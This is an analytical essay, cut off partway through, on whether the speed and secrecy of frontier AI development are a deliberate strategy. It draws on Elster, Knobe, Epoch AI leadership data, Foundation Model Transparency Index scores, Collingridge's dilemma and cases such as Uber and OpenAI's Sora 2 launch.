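# Is the speed and secrecy of frontier AI development a deliberate strategy?

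## What would make fast and secretive development a deliberate strategy?

A small group of companies trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. This group usually consists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the list varies. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote of the "four biggest AI labs", while Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an article by the news site Axios, also counted Microsoft among the top companies. The current boom began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. New models now appear every few weeks, and their developers publish little about how they build them.

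People disagree about why frontier AI development is fast and secretive. Some critics think the companies want it this way because the public can't object or set rules if it can't keep up. Others think competition and investors' money force the pace, and that nobody chose its effect on public deliberation (informed debate among citizens, the press and legislators that can still change what companies build or release). "Deliberate strategy" covers several positions in this dispute, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

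### Releases and capabilities

A model goes through several stages before the public sees it. The developer first pretrains it on an enormous dataset, which gives the model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the longest and most expensive stage. The developer then refines the model with further training, tests it, and often uses it inside the company. After that, the developer releases the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or posts it for download. The developer usually publishes a system card with the release, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

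"Pace" can mean release frequency, which is how often new models reach customers, or capability growth, which is how fast the best models improve, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. A developer could release a slightly better model every month and make little progress over a year, or release nothing for a year while its internal models improve enormously. In late 2026, according to Ya Libnan, Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and also delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Delaying a release keeps a finished model from the public but leaves it available inside the company, while delaying pretraining holds up the new capabilities themselves. The same article reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. If they were right, the models the public can see are some way behind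 the most capable ones.

Frequent releases and rapid growth behind closed doors make public deliberation harder in different ways. Journalists and legislators don't have time to keep up with frequent releases, and they can't follow hidden growth until late in the process. A critic who calls speed a strategy should specify which kind they mean.

### What outsiders cannot know

Secrecy needs similar care. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity, that is, of outsiders' inability to know how such systems work:

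- **Deliberate secrecy.** The company knows something, such as the size of a model or the contents of its training data, and keeps it back.
- **Lack of technical knowledge.** Most citizens and legislators could not make sense of the code or the engineering reports even with full access to them.
- **The nature of the models.** A large model consists of a vast set of numbers that training has adjusted, and no programmer wrote down the reasons for any particular answer. Its own makers cannot fully explain it.

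Secrecy can be a strategy only when a company deliberately withholds information. OpenAI did not choose senators' lack of training in machine learning, and an engineer who cannot explain a model's answer has no explanation to withhold. A company could exploit the public's ignorance by publishing two hundred pages of jargon instead of two plain ones, or by claiming that its model is a mystery while withholding clear test results. Both would be deliberate secrecy, because the company would be hiding a plain account or the results. The complaint that "nobody understands these systems" may well be true, but it is not evidence of a strategy.

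### One decision, described three ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model in March, and its head of testing asks for eight more weeks. A rival is rumored to be launching in April. In May, the legislature will vote on a bill that would make developers publish their data sources and wait for an outside audit before each release. The chief executive releases the model in March, with a thin system card that doesn't describe the training data.

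According to the **design claim**, she chose the date and the omission to limit what the public could decide. She wanted millions of people to depend on the model before the vote, and she wanted the bill's sponsors to have nothing concrete to cite.

According to the **benefit claim**, she released the product early to beat her rival and left out the data to stop the rival from copying it. She also knew, and was glad, that the product would already be beyond the legislators' control when they voted. When the sponsors pressed for the audit, she sent lobbyists to block it.

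According to the **pressure claim**, an April launch by the rival would have taken her customers, and her investors' next payment depended on those customers. She would gladly have taken the eight weeks if the rival had taken them too. The vote either played no part in her decision or was only something she regretted.

In all three versions, the executive releases in March with the same thin card and the same effect on the legislature. Her motive differs, and so does what she would have done in other circumstances. If the bill were not on the calendar, the executive who acted by design would lose her reason to hurry, while the other two would still release in March. Without the rival and the investors, the executive under pressure would wait the eight weeks. The one who merely benefits would also lose her original reason to hurry, but she would still have an advantage over the legislature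 to protect and might keep fighting the audit.

People inside the companies tend to describe pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. The signatories' inside knowledge gives their account some weight, but they are describing their own employers, and of the three accounts, this one flatters those employers most.

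Real cases will often be mixed. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) describes a continuum from deliberate strategy to emergent strategy, which is a pattern that forms without anyone having planned it. The types along it run from "planned" to "imposed". The design claim belongs near the planned end, and the pressure claim near the imposed one. A company may also move along the continuum, hurrying at first because it must and later because it has come to value the benefits of speed.

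### Why a benefit does not prove an intention

A common argument that fast development is a deliberate strategy is that speed weakens oversight and developers profit from weak oversight, so they move fast in order to weaken it. The social theorist Jon Elster has long criticised inferences of this form, which he calls functional explanations because they explain behaviour by its consequences instead of its causes.

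Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, identifies timing as part of the problem with explaining an act by its consequences. A cause has to come before its effect, so the consequences of a release cannot explain the release. The intention to bring about those consequences can, since it exists before the release, but showing that intention takes evidence beyond the consequences themselves.

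When behaviour recurs, however, its consequences can help explain it through a feedback loop. An infant may first cry because it is in pain, and if crying brings its parents, it may cry more than it otherwise would. Elster's rule is that anyone who explains a pattern by its benefits must show the loop, and that until they do we should treat the explanation as invalid. Even when there is a loop, the first occurrence must have had some other cause.

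The benefit claim describes such a loop. A company moves fast for commercial reasons, and its managers notice that regulators have fallen behind and act to keep regulators behind. Supporting this claim requires evidence that somebody noticed and acted. A loop can also work through selection, without anyone noticing anything, and Elster's examples of selection include market competition among firms. If investors abandon slow developers, the fast ones are left, whatever the effect on public debate. But in that case money sustains the speed, as the pressure claim holds, and the public's confusion is only a side effect.

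Elster (1979), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, mocked Marxist writers for assuming that every institution in a capitalist society exists because it serves capitalist interests. When a government acted against those interests, such writers replied that it was protecting them in the long run: "heads I win, tails you lose". The claim that fast and secretive AI development is a deliberate strategy can be abused in the same way, so that nothing developers do counts as evidence against it. Its proponents could say that developers who race ahead are outrunning regulators, and that those who slow down and ask for laws are securing their position for later.

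Elster adds that only intentional actors can take one step backwards in order to take two forwards later. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI can make plans, unlike "capitalism", so it is not absurd to suspect them of a tactical retreat. The suspicion still needs evidence that particular people made such a plan. For Elster, talk of what a firm does is at best shorthand for what individuals in it do. Other philosophers think he goes too far in objecting to functional explanation on principle, though a critic can still grant that the Marxist examples he attacked were bad ones.

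Ordinary judgement goes the other way, and an experiment suggests how strongly. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories about the chairman of a company. In the story half of them read, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as he can make. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would *help* the environment, and the chairman cared just as little about that.

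Of those who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. A second experiment, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, gave similar results: 77 percent called the harm intentional and 70 percent said the help was not. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the chairman or lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

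The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both versions, so people's verdicts differ because of whether they dislike the result. Someone who thinks it is bad that legislators cannot keep up with AI will more readily call this intentional than someone who is glad to see legislators kept out, even if they agree on every fact about the companies. Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found the same asymmetry when people judged groups, even when they attributed the intention to the group itself and not to its individual members. People can therefore easily conclude that the labs meant this to happen without having any particular person in mind.

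Knobe did not claim that ordinary usage settles what an intention is. The chairman in his study was not trying to cause the harm, but people still blamed him heavily. A developer who foresaw damage to public debate and did not care might also deserve a good deal of blame, even if the design claim is false.

### Four tests

According to Elster, people's interests and the results of their actions can only suggest a hypothesis about their motives. To find out what people's motives are, he recommends looking at what they write and say when they have no audience to impress, and at whether their conduct fits the motives they profess. Four tests for frontier developers follow from that advice.

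A developer's emails, board minutes and early drafts could reveal motives that its public statements leave out. In the French constituent assembly of 1789, some deputies justified their votes against a royal veto by the public interest, but admitted in letters to their wives that they had feared for their lives. A memo that recommended a release date *because* it fell before a vote would come close to proving the claim of deliberate strategy for that company. The absence of such a memo is much weaker evidence against the claim, since outsiders see only what emerges through lawsuits, leaks and the developers' own disclosures, and careful people do not write everything down.

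If pressure explains the haste, a developer with a comfortable lead should take more time over its tests and explain more of what it does. Cases without such pressure are hard to find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Investors may also press a company even when rivals do not. The best cases are probably choices that barely affect the race, such as how much to publish about a model that newer ones have overtaken. Slowing down when ahead would count against the claim that speed and secrecy are deliberate, but failing to slow down would not prove it, because a leader may fear losing the lead.

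**Does the developer accept a rule that binds everyone?** Under a common rule, a developer can no longer say it must hurry because a rival would otherwise get ahead. A developer that hurries only because its rivals do should welcome such a rule, while one that hurries to escape public decisions should resist it. But acceptance is limited evidence of motive, because a developer might back the rule out of sincere worry or to burden smaller competitors, and could make the same public case either way. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals for AI legislation as "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules by an industry for its own advantage. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that audits and similar requirements are fixed costs that big labs can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot.

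What a company settles for may reveal more about its motives. Elster recalls kidnappers in Costa Rica who in 1996 demanded a million dollars, a higher minimum wage, lower food prices and the release of imprisoned rebels. They accepted $200,000 and dropped the political demands, which suggests that they mainly wanted money. If a developer calls for a binding limit and is then content with a voluntary pledge, that similarly suggests it did not much want the limit. A company's refusal to support a bill is also ambiguous, since it may sincerely object to bad drafting.

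**Does the developer hide only what rivals could use?** Competition gives a developer good reason to conceal its training methods, model design and data mixture, but far less reason to conceal how often a model failed a safety test or how many serious incidents the company recorded last year. Disclosure scores, which rate companies item by item, allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of information. A developer may have other reasons to withhold information that rivals could not use. A description of how to get round a safeguard would help attackers, and a list of copyrighted books in the training data would help the copyright holders' lawyers. The silence that remains after these allowances is hard to explain by competitive pressure. It could still come from fear of embarrassment, so one would still want an internal memo setting out the strategy before concluding that the secrecy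 was deliberate strategy.

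## How fast do frontier models appear, and how much is disclosed about them?

The pace of frontier development and the amount developers disclose are easier to establish than anyone's motives. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led this ranking for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

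OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. Its o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which suggests that one company overtook another each time. Going by the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top model continuously from 11 December 2025 to June 2026, although the top model changed three times.

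Many of the changes were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro took the lead with 150.48 points against GPT-5's 150.00, although the uncertainty range around each score was nine or ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and says that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The seven-week figure therefore measures how often a new model takes the lead, which is a poor guide to how often an important advance occurs.

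### Release intervals and capability growth

Epoch AI's table also gives release dates, which show how often each company replaces its main models. The gaps below are between releases in one product line per company, excluding smaller versions.

| Developer | Models | Releases | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Six, from August 2025 to April 2026 | 28 to 98 days, median 49 |
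| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 | Six, from May 2025 to May 2026 | 42 to 111 days, median 73 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three, from June 2025 to February 2026 | About five months, then three |
| Meta | Llama 4 to Muse Spark | Two, in April 2025 and April 2026 | About a year |

The OpenAI row includes GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. Counting small and specialised models, OpenAI released models on at least ten dates between 5 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about once a month. Anthropic released a model about every six weeks between May 2025 and June 2026. Meta is the exception, with a year between its main models, so "every few weeks" describes the industry as a whole better than it describes each company.

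Anyone following the whole industry has to keep up with every company's releases. A journalist writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025 would have had Google's Gemini 3 Pro to cover on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Frontier models usually improve little over a few weeks but a great deal over a year. GPT-5.1 scored 149.84, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5, so by this measure OpenAI released a new flagship with no gain in capability. GPT-5.5 scored 158.63 in April 2026, nearly nine points more than GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. For comparison, GPT-5 scored about 21 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

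The lead continued to change after June. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That week, OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to users it had vetted. Such rankings cover models that outsiders can test, so they do not measure how advanced the developers' internal models are.

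### How the transparency index works

The most detailed measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Foundation models are large models that can serve many purposes, including frontier models and less capable ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information about a company's flagship model, and the company gets one point for disclosing it.

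The indicators fall into three groups:

- **Upstream (34 indicators)** covers what went into the model, such as the main sources of training data, the computing power and the cost.
- **Model (30 indicators)** covers the model itself, including its size and design, the tests of its capabilities and risks, and its safeguards.
- **Downstream (36 indicators)** covers what happens after release: who uses the model and for what, how the company reports misuse, and whether it protects whistleblowers.

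The team asked 23 companies to write their own reports. Seven did, and the team used public documents to write reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers then scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Companies had a week to respond to their first scores, and many had long email exchanges and meetings with the team. After this, the average score rose by almost ten points.

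A company can earn a point without revealing the fact in question. If it doesn't know how much energy its cloud provider used, for example, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. All points also count equally, so publishing terms of use adds as much to the score as publishing the results of a risk test.

The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The other large frontier developers came in the middle. The table shows their total scores and the percentage of points they earned on eight topics.

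| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired training data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power and its environmental cost | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 11% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Risks and risk tests | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| How people use the model | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
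| Monitoring after release | 57% | 43% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| **Total score out of 100** | **46** | **41** | **35** | **31** | **14** |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but very little about data and computing power, roughly as expected of companies that mainly want to keep their methods from rivals. Google, Meta and xAI fit this pattern less well. Meta disclosed more about its model's design than about its risks, and xAI earned no points for risks, safeguards or monitoring.

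IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. It doesn't show that OpenAI would lose as little by doing so, since IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. IBM puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. It also sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third with scores of 72 and 66. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for such information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

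### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by about 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024, mostly because the index team changed which companies it scored. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, presented the fall as an industry-wide decline, though it mentioned that the criteria had changed.

Nine companies appear in both years. Their published scores and year-on-year changes imply that their average fell by between five and six points, from about 55 to 49. The four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down from 49 to 41. The other three points or so of the fall came from the departure of companies that had scored above average in 2024. Changes in the list of companies therefore account for about two thirds of the fall.

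That doesn't excuse the frontier developers, because large gains at IBM and Writer obscure losses at the other seven companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost an average of about 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Google and Anthropic fell much less, from 47 to 41 and from 51 to 46.

The questions also changed. According to Wan and colleagues, 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, 36 were reworked versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some became harder. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. Harder questions could easily explain a loss of five or six points, but they less easily explain a loss of 29, particularly when IBM's score rose on the same questions.

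The better evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped publishing specific facts they had published before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) but gave no figure for its newer one. Meta at first disclosed both the type and the number of chips it used, and later only the type. These examples are too few to measure the decline, but changes to the scoring can't explain them.

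Companies also became less willing to take part. The results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that left the work to the researchers, partly because insiders can supply facts that outsiders can't find. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but gave the researchers detailed feedback instead in 2025, so some of the small decline in its score may reflect that change.

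The 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was reporting that edition's results as current in October 2026. The scores describe models that were flagships in May 2025, and disclosure may have improved since then. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expected to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. Penalties under the relevant rules were due to start only in August 2026.

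### Late and missing documents

The annual scores give little information about when a developer publishes something, which matters when leads are this short. Stanford HAI names two cases from 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, the document that explains how a developer built and trained a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 and published the model card and technical report only after a significant delay. British lawmakers took up Google's delay, citing its public commitments to release such documents.

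A late document is better than none, but it loses much of its value when models change so quickly. If a model leads for seven weeks and its model card arrives four weeks after launch, customers, journalists and officials have only the company's announcement for most of that time. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that releases models more often but prepares documents at the same speed as before will have more models without documents at any given moment.

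Twelve of the 13 companies in the index reported how capable their models were when they released them. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Google, Meta and xAI did not do both. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could make a lawsuit more likely.

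A developer can also publish a system card on time but put less in it, so checking only whether a card exists can miss a drop in disclosure. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking its rules. Its card for o3, the model in the 2025 index, gave much less detail on this.

Releasing a model for anyone to download does not make up for missing documents either. Downloaders get the weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and can run and test the model themselves, but they generally don't get an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In the transparency index, companies that release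 their weights scored higher on average, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half.

### What this does to outside testers

To check a developer's claim that its new model refuses to help with dangerous requests, outside researchers would start by repeating the developer's own tests, which requires the code and exact prompts. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs and IBM published these for capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its safeguard tests.

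The group also can't tell whether the model saw the test questions during training, because none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between their training data and their tests. The group will therefore have to design its own tests, which takes longer, and it may have to pay for access to the model. Five companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta but not OpenAI or xAI, disclosed offering credits to outside researchers.

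Some testers work under contract to the developer and get access before release. Their findings could be especially useful because the developer can still delay the model. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed which outside parties they had hired to assess risks, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. When a developer doesn't name its testers, nobody else can ask them how many days they had or what they had to leave out.

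The index team's project took a year, which gives an idea of how long careful outside work takes. The team designed the indicators between January and March 2025 and contacted companies in late April. Companies had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request, so this step alone could take nearly as long as the typical lead on Epoch AI's index. Scoring took place in July and August, the companies' responses ran into September, and the team published the results on 9 December.

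By then most of the frontier models in the index were out of date. The team had scored OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had since released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 followed two days later. Anthropic had gone from Claude 4 to Opus 4.5, Google from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Of the five companies, only Meta still had the same flagship. This matters less for an index of company habits, which change more slowly than models, than it would for a safety test, whose result applies only to the model tested.

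If a new model is an old one with a little extra training, many of the old safety test results probably still hold and testers can concentrate on what has changed, but if the developer trained it from scratch, they should start again. Outsiders often can't tell which is the case. OpenAI, Google and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, including which earlier models they derive from. This secrecy makes the speed of releases harder to cope with, because testers who don't know what has changed have to treat every release as new.

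Outsiders can use AI to work faster too. The index team built an AI agent to search for public information about the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. People still had to check everything it produced, since some of what it found only looked relevant. It was most useful for downstream topics, where information was scattered over many pages. On upstream topics such as training data and computing power, it improved on the researchers' findings for at most one indicator per company, since a faster search doesn't help much when the developer hasn't published the information.

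## How could speed and secrecy keep the public from deciding, and have they?

Critics who think that fast, secretive development shuts the public out seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from different writers, some of whom were thinking about nuclear power or taxis. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Legislators take longer to make a rule than developers take to make a model.
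2. Once a great many people use a product, a government can hardly withdraw it.
3. People who don't know how a system works, or what it has done, can't object to it precisely.
4. People see little point in debating something that they think will happen anyway.
5. Developers gain from all of this.

If the first four are true, speed and secrecy keep the public from deciding, whether or not anyone intended this. The fifth supplies a possible motive. By Elster's rule, a motive is a reason to look for a strategy but doesn't prove that there is one.

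### Rules that arrive late

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, explained in 1980 why rules for a new technology tend to come late. Early on, a government could easily change the technology's course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation* (2012), described this "Collingridge dilemma" as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it.

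Collingridge's dilemma can arise without haste or bad faith. He drew it mainly from nuclear power, pollution and the car, which all took decades to spread. Speed makes it worse by giving a legislature less time to act between learning about a harm and too many people depending on the product. Secrecy makes it worse by keeping legislators ignorant for longer than necessary. Collingridge assumed that nobody had the knowledge yet at the early stage, but a developer that has tested its model for dangerous abilities has some of it and can withhold the results.

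On Epoch AI's index, a model typically leads for about seven weeks. At that rate, about fifteen models would take the lead while a legislature spent two years on a bill. But few laws need to name a model. A duty to report serious incidents applies to the fifteenth model as well as the first. Rapid progress mostly undermines rules that depend on technical details, such as a threshold of computing power that a dangerous model built next year might not reach.

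Regulators have also done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that control often lagged and then caught up. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to control their emissions. Supporters of a rule often lost at first, but their case grew stronger as the number of cars rose and engineers showed that the controls were affordable. However, the article counts catching up later as a success only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime.

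Regulators did well when a technology was new but its harms were familiar, since even a very novel factory emits known gases. They struggled with unfamiliar kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". A general-purpose AI model is a fair example of the third and arguably of all three. Like nuclear power, which the article counts among the successes, AI has the advantage that a few technically competent organisations run the risky facilities, so a regulator knows whom to inspect. AI loses that advantage as soon as a developer posts a powerful model's weights for anyone to download.

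Collingridge thought control was possible. According to Genus and Stirling, his remedies included keeping alternatives open and choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake. He thought many small units leave a society more choice than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. If he was right, the industry's reliance on a few companies with enormous data centres is probably more worrying than how often those companies release models.

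### Products too popular to ban

Some companies have planned to act faster than the law could respond. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for building a company whose success depends largely on getting the law changed. One tactic it documents is growing "too big to ban" before regulators can respond.

Their main example was the taxi app Uber. According to an earlier draft of the article (Barry and Pollman 2016), Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, the first city where it operated. It cut fares so far that it was at times effectively paying people to ride. When Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, wanted to limit its growth in 2015, Uber put a "de Blasio" button in its app. Users who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait for a car and then a petition against the mayor's plan. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in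 five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

Barry and Pollman also quote the investor Yishan Wong on why the home-rental company Airbnb had survived. Wong reckoned that rival businesses would need time to react, and that legislators would then need time to debate, amend and pass a law before anyone could enforce it. By then, Airbnb would probably have established itself around the world, and most people would be on its side. Wong was an observer who didn't run Airbnb, but his account is about as clear a statement of the design claim as one could find for any industry.

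Frontier AI fits this model only partly. Uber was up against existing taxi laws, while most AI developers started out with no specific law to overturn, copyright being the main exception. Uber also relied on publicity. Barry and Pollman found that such companies make the dispute as public as possible, then use their supporters to pressure officials. This method amplifies one part of the public more than it keeps the public from deciding, and a company that hides what it does can't easily use it.

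Growing fast doesn't always work, either. Broadcasters sued the internet television company Aereo for copyright infringement, and it went bankrupt in 2014 after losing in the US Supreme Court. In *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), an interview in The Regulatory Review, Pollman called changing the law a highly uncertain process.

People can also come to depend on a product without any campaign. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff described how technology companies take something, such as personal data, and then wait for people to get used to it. If people still object, the companies make limited concessions and then continue in another way. She called these stages incursion, habituation, adaptation and redirection. Her theory, unlike Pollman and Barry's, predicts that objections will fade as a product becomes familiar.

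### Objecting without the details

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made the argument about missing information in *Artificial Power* (2025). It pointed to automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice. The people affected often don't know these systems are being used, and the systems are hard to understand even for those who do know. Someone who doesn't know that a computer scored their loan application can't dispute the score.

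That is a serious problem, but much of it lies with the organisations that use AI rather than those that train it. Even if OpenAI published everything about its models, the bank could still conceal that it had used one, so more detailed system cards wouldn't help the applicant.

They would help legislators, who otherwise depend on the industry's account. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people, overwhelmingly representing the technology industry, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that participants described other ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. So senators debated AI in public and at length, but the companies under discussion supplied much of the information and many of the assumptions. Leach sorted the testimony by theme,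 which can't establish whether the senators would have passed a law after hearing from different people.

Insisting too much on precise objections is dangerous. Leach cites the scholar Schneider's argument that the industry gains undue influence when people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it. A legislator can demand that chatbots stop giving dangerous instructions without fully understanding the technology, but to set a standard she needs to know how often they give them now. Developers hold most of those figures, and few of the companies in the transparency index published their risk tests at launch.

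### The story that nobody can stop it

The AI Now Institute argues that companies use "larger than life narratives around AGI and innovation" to suppress criticism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the work people do. According to the institute, talk of AGI makes many separate technical choices look like a single future that is close and certain. The supposed race with China then makes any regulation seem to help China.

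The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also dispute the idea that AGI is inevitable. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which Leach cites, they argue that existing methods could achieve many of the things companies say they want AGI for. If they're right, building one machine to do everything is only one option, and the public could reasonably prefer another. Leach attributes the pursuit of AGI to the choices of powerful people at a few companies.

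She also retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's story of a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. An estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared as the machine spread. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the workers as opponents of technology or progress. Nobody had hidden the machine from the workers, and their complaint was quite precise, but it still didn't get a fair hearing. If Winner is right, belief in inevitable progress can do harm without secrecy.

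AI executives often talk about the future as settled, but it's harder to show that this stops their listeners from objecting. The AI Now Institute's own report seems to offer evidence against this, since it says that public opinion is moving decisively against the power of technology firms and celebrates court victories against Google. Perhaps the story of inevitability influences legislators more than voters, but that would need separate evidence.

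### Do developers really gain?

Without rules, a developer can release its model sooner because it doesn't have to wait for an audit, but customers may be slower to adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of small drones. American drone users faced considerable legal uncertainty until 2016, when the Federal Aviation Administration issued clear rules. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose quickly. Similarly, a hospital may put off buying an AI system because it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake.

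A developer might well want clear rules for its customers and no rules for its own laboratory, so delay would help it in some debates and hurt it in others. Developers are therefore less likely to want to prevent all public decisions, though they could still try to prevent the ones that would harm them most.

### Sora 2, step by step

OpenAI's launch of its video generator, Sora 2, is a useful case because the events took less than three weeks and the company changed its policy in that time.

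- **Before the launch,** OpenAI told Hollywood studios and agencies that they had to opt out explicitly if they didn't want their intellectual property in Sora's videos. Ha (2025), in *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls*, takes this from a Wall Street Journal report.
- **On 30 September 2025,** OpenAI announced Sora 2 and an app for it, as Barkin (2025), in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate*, recounts. People needed an invitation to use the app, but it still climbed quickly to the top of Apple's App Store charts.
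- **Over the next few days,** users filled it with copyrighted characters, including a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu, according to Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*.
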